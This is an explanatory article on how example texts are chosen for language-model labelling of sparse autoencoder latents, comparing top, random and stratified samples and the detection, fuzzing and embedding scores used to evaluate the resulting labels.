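# Choosing activating examples for explaining sparse autoencoder latents

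## How a latent gets its label and its score

Sparse autoencoders are small neural networks that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to break that activity into parts a person can understand. Each part, called a latent, is active on some texts and zero on almost all others. Latents do not come with names, and a single autoencoder can have a million of them, so interpretability researchers usually have another language model name them. This model, the explainer, reads a few dozen short texts on which the latent was active and writes a label, which is a phrase or sentence describing what the texts have in common.

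A latent may be active on thousands of texts, strongly on a few and weakly on the rest, so someone has to choose which ones go into the prompt. A label written from only the strongest examples can miss much of what the latent responds to, but including weaker ones as well can make the label so vague that it fits nearly any text.

### Latents and the two Scope suites

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a list of numbers, and every layer of the model revises that list. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. A sparse autoencoder takes such a list, the vector $x$, and computes

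$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

Training brings the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ closer to $x$ while keeping most entries of $f(x)$ at zero. The vector $f(x)$ is much longer than $x$, and each of its entries is one latent. A latent's activation at a given token is the value of its entry there, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Many papers call the latents "features". In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) reserve that word for the concepts that the language model itself may represent, and use "latent" for what the autoencoder has learned.

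The function $\sigma$ determines when a latent counts as active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries at each token and sets the rest to zero. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets anything below it to zero. Both rules remove faint activations before examples are sampled. Gao and colleagues list this as an advantage of TopK, because a random sample of a latent's activating texts is then more likely to share one meaning.

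Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open suite for the Gemma 2 models, contains more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total. It covers every layer of the 2B model (26 layers) and the 9B model (42 layers) at three sites: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (the feed-forward part of a layer), and the residual stream (the running sum that carries information from one layer to the next). The 9B model has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 131,000 latents at all three sites in every layer. The largest dictionaries in the suite have about a million latents, but they are available at only a few layers. The 27B model has autoencoders at only three layers.

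He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, did the same for Llama 3.1 8B. Their suite has 256 autoencoders, one for each combination of 32 layers, four sites and two widths (about 32,000 and 131,000 latents). At the fourth site, they trained transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but predict the MLP's output from its input. They trained with a TopK rule at $k = 50$ and afterwards replaced it with a threshold that leaves about 50 latents active on average.

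Most of what researchers know about choosing examples comes from work on Gemma Scope. Some labelling experiments use Llama 3.1 8B, but with autoencoders that the experimenters trained themselves, so their results apply to Llama Scope only by analogy. A newer suite, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

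### From a corpus to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) described the full labelling procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* and released it as a software library, Delphi. A post on the forum LessWrong, *automating interpretability with agents*, calls Delphi the current standard for the task.

The first step is to run the language model over a corpus and store every nonzero activation with its position. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a collection of web text, in sequences of 256 tokens. The corpus determines which latents can get a decent label. In the dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, on average 30% of the latents in a layer fired no more than 200 times on RedPajama-v2, and 15% never fired. On the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoders' training data, 15% fired fewer than 200 times and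 only 1% never fired.

Next the software cuts 32-token contexts out of the stored text, with the active token at any position. A latent that depends on something several paragraphs back will therefore look arbitrary to the explainer, and Paulo and colleagues expect their method to describe such latents badly. A component called the sampler then splits the contexts into two sets, one for writing the label and one for testing it, according to EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation of Delphi.

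The explainer receives 40 contexts from the first set. The exact number made little difference when Paulo and colleagues varied it. The median fuzzing score (defined below; guessing gives about 0.5) was 0.73 with 10 examples, 0.76 with 40 and 0.75 with 60.

Each context appears whole in the prompt, with double angle brackets around the active tokens and their activation strengths listed after the text. In one worked example, the brackets enclose "over the moon" and the three words have strengths of 5, 6 and 9. The strengths let the explainer distinguish strong activations from weak ones, but it seems to make little use of them, since removing them lowered the median scores by only 0.01.

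The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in these experiments, is instructed to write one short description of the patterns in the text. It should not list alternative readings, and it need not mention examples it finds uninformative. Given a mixed set of examples, it can either treat the weak cases as noise and describe the strong ones, or use wording loose enough to cover them all.

### Three ways to fill forty places

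Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, list the type of example shown as one of the extra settings that make label scores hard to compare. To illustrate the options, suppose a latent is active in 1,000 of the stored contexts, and a context's strength is its highest token activation. Strengths range from just above 0 to 10, and most are low: 400 contexts are below 1, 240 are between 1 and 2, 277 are between 2 and 5, and 83 are above 5, of which only six exceed 9.

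A top sample consists of the 40 contexts that activate the latent most strongly. A milder version draws 40 at random from, for example, the top 200.

A random sample draws 40 of the 1,000 with equal chances, whatever their strength.

To draw a stratified sample, a researcher divides the contexts into bands by strength and takes a fixed number from each, here four from each of ten bands. The bands can have equal counts or equal widths, and "stratified" can mean either. Bands of equal count (quantiles, or deciles when there are ten) hold 100 contexts each. Bands of equal width each span one unit of strength, and the lowest holds 400 contexts while the highest holds six.

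The table gives the number of places that each range of strength can expect.

| Sample of 40 | Strength 0–1 (400 contexts) | 1–2 (240) | 2–5 (277) | 5–10 (83) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 strongest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Random draw from the strongest 200 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 16.6 |
| Random draw from all 1,000 | 16 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 3.3 |
| Stratified, bands of equal count | 16 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 3.3 |
| Stratified, bands of equal width | 4 | 4 | 12 | 20 |

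The random sample and the equal-count sample have identical rows because both give every context, strong or weak, a 4% chance of being chosen. The random draw takes 40 of the 1,000 contexts, and the equal-count sample takes 4 of the 100 in each band.

What differs is the luck of the draw. The equal-count sample always has exactly four contexts from the strongest tenth. A random sample has four on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.9, and roughly one random draw in eight misses at least one of the ten bands entirely. The same holds for the average strength of the sample. Write the variance of strength over all 1,000 contexts as $\sigma^2 = \sigma_W^2 + \sigma_B^2$, where $\sigma_W^2$ is the average variance within bands and $\sigma_B^2$ the variance between the band averages. Then, very nearly,

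$$\mathrm{Var}_{random} = 0.96\,\frac{\sigma_W^2 + \sigma_B^2}{40}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{stratified} = 0.96\,\frac{\sigma_W^2}{40}.$$

The factor of 0.96 accounts for the draw using up 4% of the contexts. Fixed quotas remove the variance that comes from differences between bands. They help most when a latent's meaning changes with its activation strength, and hardly at all when its meaning stays the same. Averaged over many latents, labels from the two samples should therefore not differ much.

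Bands of equal width give a quite different sample. Half of the places go to the 83 contexts with activations above 5, which are about 8% of the total. A context in the highest band has a four in six chance of reaching the explainer, compared with one in a hundred for a context in the lowest. This sample falls between a top sample and a random one, and anyone who treats it as a quantile sample will misjudge how much weakly activating text the explainer saw.

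Paulo and colleagues mean equal counts. They describe the method for a related experiment on how latents affect a model's output, where they sort the activating contexts by maximum activation, then take eight from the lowest fifth, eight from the next, and so on, for a total of 40. Using a top sample instead of either of the broader ones changes the scores that labels get, so it matters what the scores measure.

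### A label as a classifier

The older way to test a label is simulation, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for labels of single neurons. A language model reads the label and predicts the activation at each token of a text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B costs at least $3,600 by simulation and about $600 by detection.

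Paulo and colleagues instead treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier. Given the label, a language model called the scorer should be able to tell texts on which the latent is active from texts on which it is not. Their argument is that a latent is at zero nearly everywhere, so whether it fires at all accounts for most of the variation in its activation. Two numbers then describe a label. Label recall is the share of activating examples that it leads the scorer to accept, and label specificity is the share of non-activating examples that it leads the scorer to reject. (Paulo and colleagues call the first of these sensitivity.) Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, a scoring page on a public website for browsing latents, combines the two in a plain average:

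$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{label recall} + \text{label specificity}).$$

A label that fits every text has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, and so scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

The usual test set has 100 activating examples, ten from each decile of activation strength, and 100 non-activating ones. This even split is unrepresentative, since most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the corpus. A label with a recall and specificity of 0.9 scores 0.9, and nine in ten of the test texts it picks out activate the latent. In a corpus where only one context in a thousand activates the latent, fewer than one in a hundred of the texts it picks out would do so.

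The scores come from two tests, detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scorer receives the label and five unmarked texts in shuffled order, and judges whether the latent is active anywhere in each text. This tests whether the label describes the right kind of text. In fuzzing, some tokens in the texts are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are on the tokens where the latent is active, which tests whether the label describes the right kind of token.

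Researchers have built the wrongly marked examples in more than one way. In July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, described an early version that used only activating texts. Of seven texts from each decile, five had marks on the active tokens and two had marks on randomly chosen inactive tokens. On inspection, the group found that its scorer was very bad at spotting the wrong marks. The version that Neuronpedia documents puts random marks on non-activating texts. A scorer can reject these examples because the marked token is wrong or because the whole text is off the subject. This makes the test easier, so fuzzing scores from the two versions are not comparable.

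Scores from both tests correlate moderately well with human ratings. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted about 700 contexts, and the rank correlation with those ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. Labels written by people do not score higher than labels written by models. In the same study they scored about as well as Llama 70B's, and in *automating interpretability with agents*, labels by human interpretability researchers scored 58%, against 84% for Delphi's. A score measures how well a language model can sort texts using the label, and a description that helps a person may be less useful for that.

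### Too broad and too narrow

EleutherAI illustrates the two ways a label can fail with a latent that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it covers every activating text but also many others. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it covers only activating texts but misses those with "won't". The example goes back to one that Gao and colleagues took from the 2023 work on neurons, where a description covering every "stop" got a high simulation score although the unit responded only to "don't stop" and "can't stop".

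Suppose 60 of the 100 activating test texts contain "don't stop", the other 40 contain "won't stop", and one in a hundred of the non-activating texts happens to contain "stop". Detection would give the broad label a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0.99, for a score of 0.995. The narrow label would have a recall of 0.6 and a specificity of 1, for a score of 0.8. Both labels are wrong, but detection heavily penalizes only the narrow one. As Paulo and colleagues point out, random non-activating text hardly ever contains the word in question, so it cannot show whether a latent responds to the word everywhere or only in a certain setting. If half of the non-activating texts were near misses with "stop" in some other phrase, the broad label's score would drop to about 0.75, below the narrow label's 0.8.

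The choice of activating examples does more to prevent a label that is too narrow than one that is too broad. Suppose that "don't stop" activates the latent more strongly than "won't stop". The 40 strongest contexts may then all contain "don't", which gives the explainer no evidence that the latent also activates on "won't stop". A random or stratified sample would include about 16 contexts with "won't", which makes the narrow label unlikely. None of these samples does much to prevent the broad label, because they contain only activating texts and so never show a "stop" that doesn't activate the latent. To avoid the broad label, the explainer has to identify the negation before every "stop" as relevant and include it in the label.

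### When detection and fuzzing disagree

Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between fuzzing and detection scores across 800 labels for Gemma 2 9B latents, so a label that does well on one usually does well on the other. Latent 2 of layer 8, in the residual stream dictionary of 131,000 latents, is an exception. Its label is "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", with a note that the tone is often formal or descriptive. The label scores 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection.

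The latent fires on phrases such as "is needed" in "This is needed because Magento" and on the "is" of "this is technically correct syntax". In fuzzing, the scorer accepts these examples because the marked text contains a linking verb, which matches the label. Random marks seldom fall on such a verb, so they are easy to reject. Detection removes the marks, and the score there is 0.43, slightly worse than chance. Almost any 32-token English passage contains a linking verb, and the label doesn't specify which passages count. The scorer rejected both sentences quoted above and accepted others on which the latent doesn't fire, including one about preventing larger problems that ends "is better in the long run".

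This label names the right tokens but omits the context in which they matter, the same fault as in "the word 'stop'". Detection exposes the fault here only because linking verbs are so common that even random non-activating texts are full of them. With a rarer word, a label with the same fault would pass both tests.

A label can also score high on fuzzing while being vague about which tokens activate the latent. The label for latent 281 of the same layer describes web addresses that contain query parameters, and it scores 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer sees marks either on part of a web address or on something else altogether, and the label is enough to tell these cases apart. Simulation requires the scorer to predict which parts of the address activate the latent, which the label doesn't specify.

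## The first comparison of samples, on GPT-2 and Llama 3 latents

In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic both used language models to write labels from example texts. OpenAI showed its model only the texts that activated a neuron most strongly, while Anthropic included texts from every level of activation. In July 2024, EleutherAI compared top samples with broader ones on sparse autoencoder latents. Labels written from top samples scored worse, though part of the gap probably comes from how EleutherAI built its test.

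### Top examples and an early warning

People were reading top examples well before language models did. They reasoned that if the texts that activate a unit most strongly share a feature, the unit probably detects it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how this can go wrong. BERT is an early language model from Google, and its last layer summarizes a sentence in 768 numbers, which the researchers treated as neurons. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about what a song meant. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from a set of novels were about someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

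The researchers then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which were top examples and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 4 of the 29 random sets. But they also found a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets of top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, so a clear pattern in ten top sentences is weak evidence that a unit represents anything in particular.

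This is partly because BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along a direction are often neighbours, so they resemble one another whatever the direction encodes. Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to check several corpora, but that would not by itself show them any weak activations. A BERT neuron, unlike a latent, also has some value for every sentence. Still, the BERT results were a reason to distrust a meaning inferred from the top ten sentences.

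Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the practice at OpenAI by having GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through the model and, for each neuron, picked the five with the highest activation at any single token. GPT-4 read these as a list, with one token and its activation per line. David Atkinson and Sheridan Feucht (2024), in course notes titled *Automated Interpretability*, instead give the top 20 of 50,000 texts, and say strongly activating texts were chosen because they had worked better for the explainer than random ones.

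The test leaned towards strong activations too. Random texts seldom activate a neuron strongly, so scores from a small random set are unreliable. Bills and colleagues also reported scores on a mixture of top and random texts. More than 1,000 neurons received labels that scored at least 0.8. When OpenAI announced the work, it interpreted such a score to mean that the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", but it made no such claim about weaker activations.

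### Examples from every level of activation

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a small one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They objected to top samples because many neurons with several unrelated meanings seem to have only one when a researcher looks only at the examples that activate them most.

One of their latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. When its activation is above 5, 98% of the tokens belong to Arabic text, but when it is barely active, only 25% do. An explainer given only the top activations would see almost none of the non-Arabic tokens.

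Bricken and colleagues therefore divided each latent's activations into intervals and gave their explainer, Claude 2, examples from every interval. They built the test in much the same way.

| Kind of example | Shown to the explainer | Used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Highest interval | 10 | 6 |
| Twelve other intervals, two examples each | 24 | 24 |
| Random text | 5 | 10 |
| The top activating tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |
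| Total | 49 | 60 |

The ten examples in the fourth row are near misses. For a latent that fires on "the" in writing about machine learning, they would contain "the" in writing about something else. They can help an explainer avoid a label that is too broad.

The 49 examples come from intervals of equal width in activation strength, although EleutherAI later described them as coming from different quantiles. Equal-width intervals favour strong activations, and readers can't tell how common each level is. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response to Anthropic's follow-up work, suggested printing the share of activations beside each interval, for example "0.4% of activations".

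Bricken and colleagues did not test their mixture against a top sample. They also gave two reasons for caring less about weak activations. First, larger activations affect the model's predictions more, so interpreting them correctly matters most. Second, a latent may point in a slightly different direction from the one the autoencoder would ideally have learned, which could make its weak activations inconsistent. An explainer that tries to cover those activations may describe an error of the autoencoder.

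### EleutherAI's nine samples

EleutherAI used Llama 3 70B as both explainer and scorer. The latents came from TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 and from autoencoders that the group had trained itself for Llama 3 8B. The latter are not part of Llama Scope, which covers the later Llama 3.1 8B. EleutherAI gave no number of latents for this comparison. (A separate test of explainer models in the same study used 350 GPT-2 latents.)

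The explainer received one of nine samples:

- the 10, 20 or 40 strongest examples;
- 20 or 40 examples drawn from the strongest 200;
- 10, 20 or 40 examples drawn at random from all activating examples;
- a mixture of 20 examples from the strongest 200 and 20 from all.

None of these samples is stratified. The mixture falls between a top sample and a random one. For the latent with 1,000 activating contexts in the previous section, it would include about ten contexts with strengths above 5 and about 13 with strengths below 2. A random sample of 40 would include about three above 5 and 26 below 2. Some newer pipelines also mix strong and weak examples.

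For detection, EleutherAI tested each label on 50 activating examples, five from each decile of activation strength, and on 20 random non-activating texts. For fuzzing, it used its early version of the test, in which all 70 texts activate the latent and 20 of them have wrong marks. Each score is again the average of label recall and label specificity, which EleutherAI calls balanced accuracy.

On GPT-2, labels written from only the top examples did worse in detection than labels written from the whole range of activations. The trend was similar in fuzzing. EleutherAI published these results as charts and didn't state the size of the difference in its written summary. It described the labels from top examples as narrow, and those from random samples as better at covering the less strongly activating examples.

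The group also looked more closely at three randomly chosen latents from the early layers of GPT-2. It ran both tests on 1,000 examples, sorted them into 20 intervals of activation, and compared a label from a top sample with one from the whole distribution. The label from the whole distribution performed better across the range. Three latents are too few to show how often this happens, but the plots support the idea that top-sample labels score lower on weaker activations.

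The results for Llama 3 8B are less informative about sampling. EleutherAI mainly observed that labels for these latents scored lower than labels for GPT-2 latents. It suggested that the Llama dictionaries might be too small relative to the model, or that their latents might need more complicated labels. When it wrote that top samples do worse, it was referring to GPT-2. Paulo and colleagues, who include members of the same team, later compared samples on Gemma latents.

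EleutherAI also noted that weak activations are harder to score and tend to be less related to what the latent mainly represents, especially in coarser dictionaries. The best sample may therefore vary between dictionaries, because a random sample fills the prompt with unrelated texts if a latent's weak activations are mostly unrelated to its strong ones.

### Matching the explainer's sample to the test

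EleutherAI explained its result by saying that "matching the train and test distribution should lead to higher scores". The training data here are the examples the explainer reads, and the test data are the examples the scorer judges. A random sample contains strong and weak activations in about the same proportions as a test set with equal numbers from each decile. A top sample contains only the strongest activations, so it leaves out most of the range that the test set covers.

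To see how much this can matter, let $r_d$ be a label's recall on examples from decile $d$, and $w_d$ the share of activating test examples taken from that decile. Then

$$\text{label recall} = \sum_{d=1}^{10} w_d\, r_d .$$

EleutherAI set every $w_d$ to 0.1. The following table uses invented numbers for two labels of the same latent to show what happens if all the activating test examples come from the top two deciles instead.

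| | Label from a top sample | Label from a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in the top two deciles | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Recall in the other eight | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Score, test from all deciles | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Score, test from the top two | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The labels are the same in both tests, but the winner changes. This may also partly explain why Bills and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about top examples, since their test included many strong activations. It may not be the whole explanation, because they worked with neurons, scored by simulation, and compared top examples with random texts rather than random activating ones.

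Each decile contains a tenth of the activating examples, so recall on the decile test estimates the share of all activating examples that the label covers. That share is the right measure for predicting whether a latent will be active at all, and the random sample has a real advantage for this purpose. But someone who wants to know how the latent affects the model's output has reason to give strong activations more weight, as Bricken and colleagues argued. The decile test then undervalues a label that describes only strong activations.

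Weighting everything by how often it occurs also doesn't produce a neutral test. Bricken and colleagues tried this on all text, including text where the latent is inactive. Their latents typically fire on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens, so nearly all the weight went to inactive text. A label could score well if it led Claude to predict zero almost everywhere, which favoured labels that were too restrictive.

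A bigger problem with EleutherAI's comparison is that it hardly penalizes labels for being too broad. The 20 non-activating texts in the detection test were random rather than near misses. Showing the explainer a random sample of activating examples can therefore lead it to write looser labels that raise recall with little loss of measured specificity.

EleutherAI had evidence that its labels were too loose. When it replaced the random non-activating texts with top examples of the ten most similar latents, balanced accuracy fell from above 80% to about chance. The labels may not account for all of that drop, because similar latents often fire on the same texts and the group had not removed the overlaps. In another test, it had a language model write ten examples to fit each of 300 labels, and for a significant fraction of the labels, the texts failed to activate the latent. The group suspected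 that the labels left out necessary context, or that the model writing the texts was too weak. EleutherAI did not break down either result by sample, so we can't tell from these tests whether labels from random samples were broader than the others.

### Why fuzzing adds little support

EleutherAI found no correlation between fuzzing and detection scores for labels written from random samples, the labels that had come out ahead. Agreement between the two tests would normally make those labels' advantage more convincing. The group had plotted both scores for labels written from the top 20 examples as well, to see where the tests diverged.

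The scorer's failure to spot wrong marks further weakens the fuzzing results. On correctly marked texts, fuzzing and detection mostly agreed. EleutherAI thought spotting the wrong marks might be too hard for the model, which worried them because random marks should be easy to reject. One difficulty is that every text activates the latent, so a label such as "writing about football" fits the text wherever the marks are, and the scorer has no reason to reject it.

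If the scorer accepts nearly all wrongly marked texts, specificity is close to zero for every label and the difference between two labels' fuzzing scores is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_{random} - r_{top}),$$

where $r$ is each label's recall on correctly marked texts. Fuzzing then rewards the same thing as the activating half of the detection test, so the similar trend on GPT-2 is not independent confirmation.

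This could also explain the missing correlation, though EleutherAI did not test it. Labels from top samples probably differ a lot in recall, which affects both scores and makes them correlate. If labels from random samples nearly all have high recall, they differ mostly in specificity, which detection measures against unrelated text and this version of fuzzing barely measured. The two scores usually agreed in the later work on Gemma latents, but that does not correct the flaw in the GPT-2 fuzzing results.

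## Top, stratified and random samples on Gemma Scope latents

Paulo and colleagues compared samples again on latents of Gemma 2 9B, adding a stratified sample and using 100 non-activating texts per latent instead of EleutherAI's 20. Labels from stratified and random samples scored slightly higher than labels from top samples on fuzzing and detection. Labels from top samples scored highest on a third measure, which uses text embeddings. These differences are all small compared with the variation in scores between latents.

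### The experiment

Paulo and colleagues used more than 500 latents to test one setting of the labelling procedure at a time. For the sampling test, they took latents from the residual stream dictionary of 131,000 latents. The explainer read 40 contexts of 32 tokens for each latent. These contexts were a random sample in one condition and a sample stratified by quantile in another. For the third condition, the researchers say only that they sampled from the top examples, which could mean the 40 strongest or a draw from a somewhat larger pool.

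They tested every label on the usual 100 activating texts, ten from each decile, and 100 random non-activating ones. This gives only a rough score for any single label. For a label with a recall of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.88, for example, the random choice of test texts shifts the score by about 0.03 in either direction. The comparison is informative only because it covers hundreds of latents.

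Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, compressed to four bits per weight, both wrote the labels and scored them. *DECODE* (2026), a study that labels Gemma 2 9B latents with three different explainers, notes that a model may score its own labels too highly, though this is less of a risk when it sorts texts than when it rates a label's quality. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids the problem by having two models write labels and test each other's. In the sampling experiment, any such bias probably raised the scores for all three samples by similar amounts, so it is unlikely to have changed their order.

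The table gives the median score for each sample, with the range of the middle half of latents in brackets.

| Source of the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.74 (0.62–0.84) | 0.76 (0.68–0.86) | 0.66 (0.56–0.78) |
| Stratified sample | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.77 (0.69–0.87) | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) |
| Top sample | 0.72 (0.62–0.82) | 0.73 (0.64–0.83) | 0.70 (0.58–0.80) |
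| Random label | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.44–0.57) |

The last row is a baseline of random labels, probably made by shuffling the real ones among latents, as the researchers did in a related experiment on how latents affect the model's output. They also labelled latents of an autoencoder with random weights, and those labels scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. Labels made from any of the three samples therefore score closer to the best labels in the table than to useless ones.

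### How large the differences are

Paulo and colleagues write that the broad samples "significantly improved the scores", but their table gives only medians and quartiles, with no test of the differences. With 500 latents and spreads this wide, each median is uncertain by roughly a little under 0.01, and the difference between two medians by slightly more than 0.01. The stratified sample leads the top sample by 0.04 in fuzzing, which is well beyond that uncertainty, and by 0.02 in detection, which is not clearly beyond it. This calculation treats the table's rows as if they came from different latents, but they share the same ones, so comparing labels latent by latent would be more precise.

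We can infer little about a given latent even from the fuzzing difference. If scores roughly follow a bell curve and we pick one random label from the stratified row and one from the top row, for unrelated latents, the stratified label has the higher fuzzing score about 58% of the time.

There are also reasons to trust fuzzing less than detection. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) compared four scores on other models. They found that detection was the most stable and that fuzzing was unreliable whatever they varied, including the random draw of examples. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that, on fuzzing items rebuilt from Neuronpedia's Gemma Scope examples, simple rules that use only the number or position of the marks can score above 0.9 without any label. A scorer that relied on such cues would give good and bad labels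 much the same score.

That result is for Neuronpedia's version of the scorer. In the sampling experiment, random labels scored 0.51 on fuzzing. If Llama had been following the marks alone, those labels would have scored well above 0.5, so the cues probably don't explain the ranking of the samples.

### The embedding score

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. Search engines use such models to find documents that match a query. Paulo and colleagues use one to score labels, with the label as the query and the test texts as the documents. The query includes an instruction to retrieve sentences related to the label.

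Let $q$ be the vector of the query, $A$ the set of activating texts and $N$ the set of non-activating ones. Ignoring ties, the score is

$$E = \frac{1}{|A|\,|N|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{n \in N} \mathbf{1}\big[\cos(q, a) > \cos(q, n)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the activating text is closer to the label than the non-activating one, and 0 otherwise. With 100 texts of each kind there are 10,000 pairs, and $E$ is the share of them that the embedding model puts in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. The model, Stella-400M, has only 400 million parameters, and a version of the test with a 7-billion-parameter model gave similar scores. Scoring 100,000 latents this way costs about $50, less than a tenth of what detection costs with Llama 70B.

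The top sample scores highest on the embedding test, at 0.70, against 0.68 for the stratified sample and 0.66 for the random one. Part of the reason may be that this test doesn't require a yes-or-no judgment. For example, the label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow for the latent that also fires on "won't stop". In detection, a scorer that follows the label strictly will reject every text with "won't stop", which lowers recall. In the embedding test, such a text only has to be closer to the label than a random piece of web text is, and it very likely will be, so a label that is too narrow loses much less.

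The embedding score also depends heavily on subject matter. Latent 8 of layer 24 has a label about logical operators and conjunctions. It fires on the word "plus" in a sentence about the cost of installing a unit, and again at the start of a remark about potato bread. The label scores 0.73 on simulation, because the simulator can identify "plus" as the active token. Its embedding score is 0.43, which is below chance, because a sentence about potato bread doesn't resemble a description of conjunctions even when it contains one.

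Latent 10 of layer 16 is the opposite case. Its label describes verbs, prepositions and adverbs that connect clauses or indicate movement. The simulator picks the wrong tokens and scores 0.04, but most of the activating texts mention some kind of motion, and the embedding score is 0.74.

If top samples tend to produce labels that name a concrete subject, and broad samples produce more labels that use grammatical terms, that difference alone would put top samples ahead on embedding score. Paulo and colleagues did not test this. The lead may also reflect better labels, since labels written by people got the highest embedding score in the study, 0.71 on a set of 100 latents, against 0.67 for Llama 70B's labels on the larger set.

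Across 800 labels, the embedding score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with detection but only 0.41 with fuzzing. This makes sense because detection and embedding both score whole texts, while fuzzing scores tokens. Across 81 labels, the correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, but that is too few labels to say confidently that fuzzing is closer to human judgement. Correlations of that size show that the scores can generally separate good labels from bad ones, but a reader might not notice the difference between labels scoring 0.73 and 0.77.

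### Recall by strength of activation

Paulo and colleagues also plotted the scorer's accuracy separately for non-activating texts and for each decile of activating texts. Each decile's point is an average of more than 5,000 judgements, from ten texts for each of more than 500 latents.

Labels from top samples were more accurate on non-activating texts (higher specificity) than labels from random or stratified samples, but their overall recall was lower. Recall fell towards the weakest activation deciles for all three kinds of label, and it fell fastest for labels from top samples.

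The curves come without numbers in the text, but the table of medians limits how the two effects can compare. If a top sample raises specificity by $\Delta s$ and lowers recall by $\Delta r$, relative to a stratified one, the stratified sample's lead is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\Delta r - \Delta s).$$

For detection the lead is 0.02, so the loss in recall is about 0.04 larger than the gain in specificity. For fuzzing it is about 0.08 larger. These are estimates, since medians don't add up exactly as averages do. If specificity in detection rose by 0.05, for example, recall would have to fall by about 0.09, which is nine of the 100 activating test texts. A top sample may well gain in specificity most of what it loses in recall, which would explain why two visibly different kinds of label get nearly the same score.

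Recall also falls for the broad samples, and the reason is less obvious. On average, a random sample has as many texts from the weakest tenth of activations as from the strongest tenth, so the explainer gets plenty of weak examples. The weakest activations of many latents may be impossible to describe in a sentence. Or the explainer may base its explanation only on a pattern in the strong examples, which its instructions allow. Either would limit how much a broader sample can improve recall on weak activations.

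Paulo and colleagues found that labels from broad samples cover more of the activating texts but sometimes describe the strongest ones less well. An explainer that must describe 40 mixed texts in one phrase may produce a label like "words that indicate a relationship" when the strongest texts share a much more specific subject.

### A ranking that depends on the test

The following example uses invented numbers, chosen to give the median detection scores of 0.72 and 0.74. One label for the latent is narrow, as labels from top samples tend to be, and the other is broad.

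| | Narrow label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Recall, ten texts from every decile | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Score | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Recall, strongest activations only | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Score | 0.925 | 0.84 |

When the test covers all deciles, the broad label has 0.11 higher recall and 0.07 lower specificity than the narrow label, so its overall score is 0.02 higher. When the test uses only the strongest activations, the narrow label scores 0.085 higher.

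A much smaller change to the test is enough to reverse the order. Suppose the last recall row refers to the top decile. The average recall in the other nine deciles must then be about 0.44 for the narrow label and 0.58 for the broad one. If a share $t$ of the activating test texts comes from the top decile and the rest evenly from the others, the broad label's advantage in recall is

$$0.133\,(1 - t) - 0.10\,t = 0.133 - 0.233\,t,$$

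and it has to exceed 0.07 for the broad label to win. That holds only while $t$ is below about 0.27. In the decile test $t$ is 0.1. So a researcher who takes three in ten of the activating test texts from the top decile, which may seem a mild preference for clear cases, would conclude that the narrow label is better.

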